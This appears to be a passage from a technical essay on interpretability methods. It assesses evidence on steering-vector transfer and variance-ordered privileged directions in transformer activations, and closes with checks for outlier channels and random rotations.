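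The evidence on steering is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. McCann applied three steering vectors from one Pythia copy to the others without rotating them, and they changed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original copy. This shows that the vectors don't transfer unchanged. Showing that a rotation makes them transfer would require rotating them and measuring whether they produce the intended behaviour.

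### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

In 2026, Guda proposed a different kind of privilege in a single-author preprint and accompanying forum posts. Guda takes the direction in the unembedding matrix that belongs to the model's predicted token, removes it from the residual stream, and sorts the rest by how much it varies across prompts into a few high-variance directions, a second group, and a large remainder. These directions differ from prompt to prompt and have no fixed relation to the stored channels. Rotating the stream and the weights together would rotate these directions too, so this kind of privilege is compatible with the rotation argument.

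To test whether the ordering matters, Guda scrambled each group at every step while ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 story openings. Scrambling the high-variance group changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, and often changed the kind of response too, such as asking for clarification instead of continuing the story. Scrambling the second group changed the output after 5.6 tokens, usually without changing the kind of response. Scrambling a random set of 12 directions changed the output after 22.9 tokens.

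These interventions also differ in size. Activations vary most along the directions in the high-variance group, so scrambling that group probably moves the vector further. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are an imperfect control. A better control would move the vector the same distance in each case.

Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 channels are typically about 89 degrees apart. Guda also finds it striking that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, but these angles are smaller than chance would give, so they don't show that the model keeps its predictions away from those directions.

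Outlier channels may also affect the ordering, because an outlier that varies strongly between prompts would tend to fall into the high-variance group. Repeating the analysis without these channels would test this. Guda uses "privileged" for directions with a special relation to the model's output, while Elhage and colleagues use it for the stored coordinates, so evidence for one kind of privilege is not evidence for the other.

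### What to check

Before interpreting activations, an analyst should plot the average size of each channel, showing the first token separately and noting whether the values come from before or after a normalization and its gains. This takes little time and reveals both persistent outliers and massive activations. Large components can also lie along directions that aren't channels, especially in models trained with Muon or SOAP, so the plot should include the largest principal components.

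The next check is to repeat the analysis without the outlier channels, and again with them rescaled to the size of the others. If two groups of tokens look similar only because of one outlier channel, the similarity will disappear. In experiments that change the running model, replacing a channel with its average value is usually better than setting it to zero.

The last check is to rotate the activations randomly and rerun the analysis. Cosine similarities and principal component variances should stay the same; if they change, the code probably has a mistake. Rankings of individual channels and single-channel thresholds should change. If a single-channel result is just as strong along the rotated axes, it doesn't depend on the stored channels. If it weakens or disappears, it depends on alignment with those channels, and the analyst should not expect to find it in the same channel of another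 copy of the model, or in any single channel of a model trained without aligned outliers.
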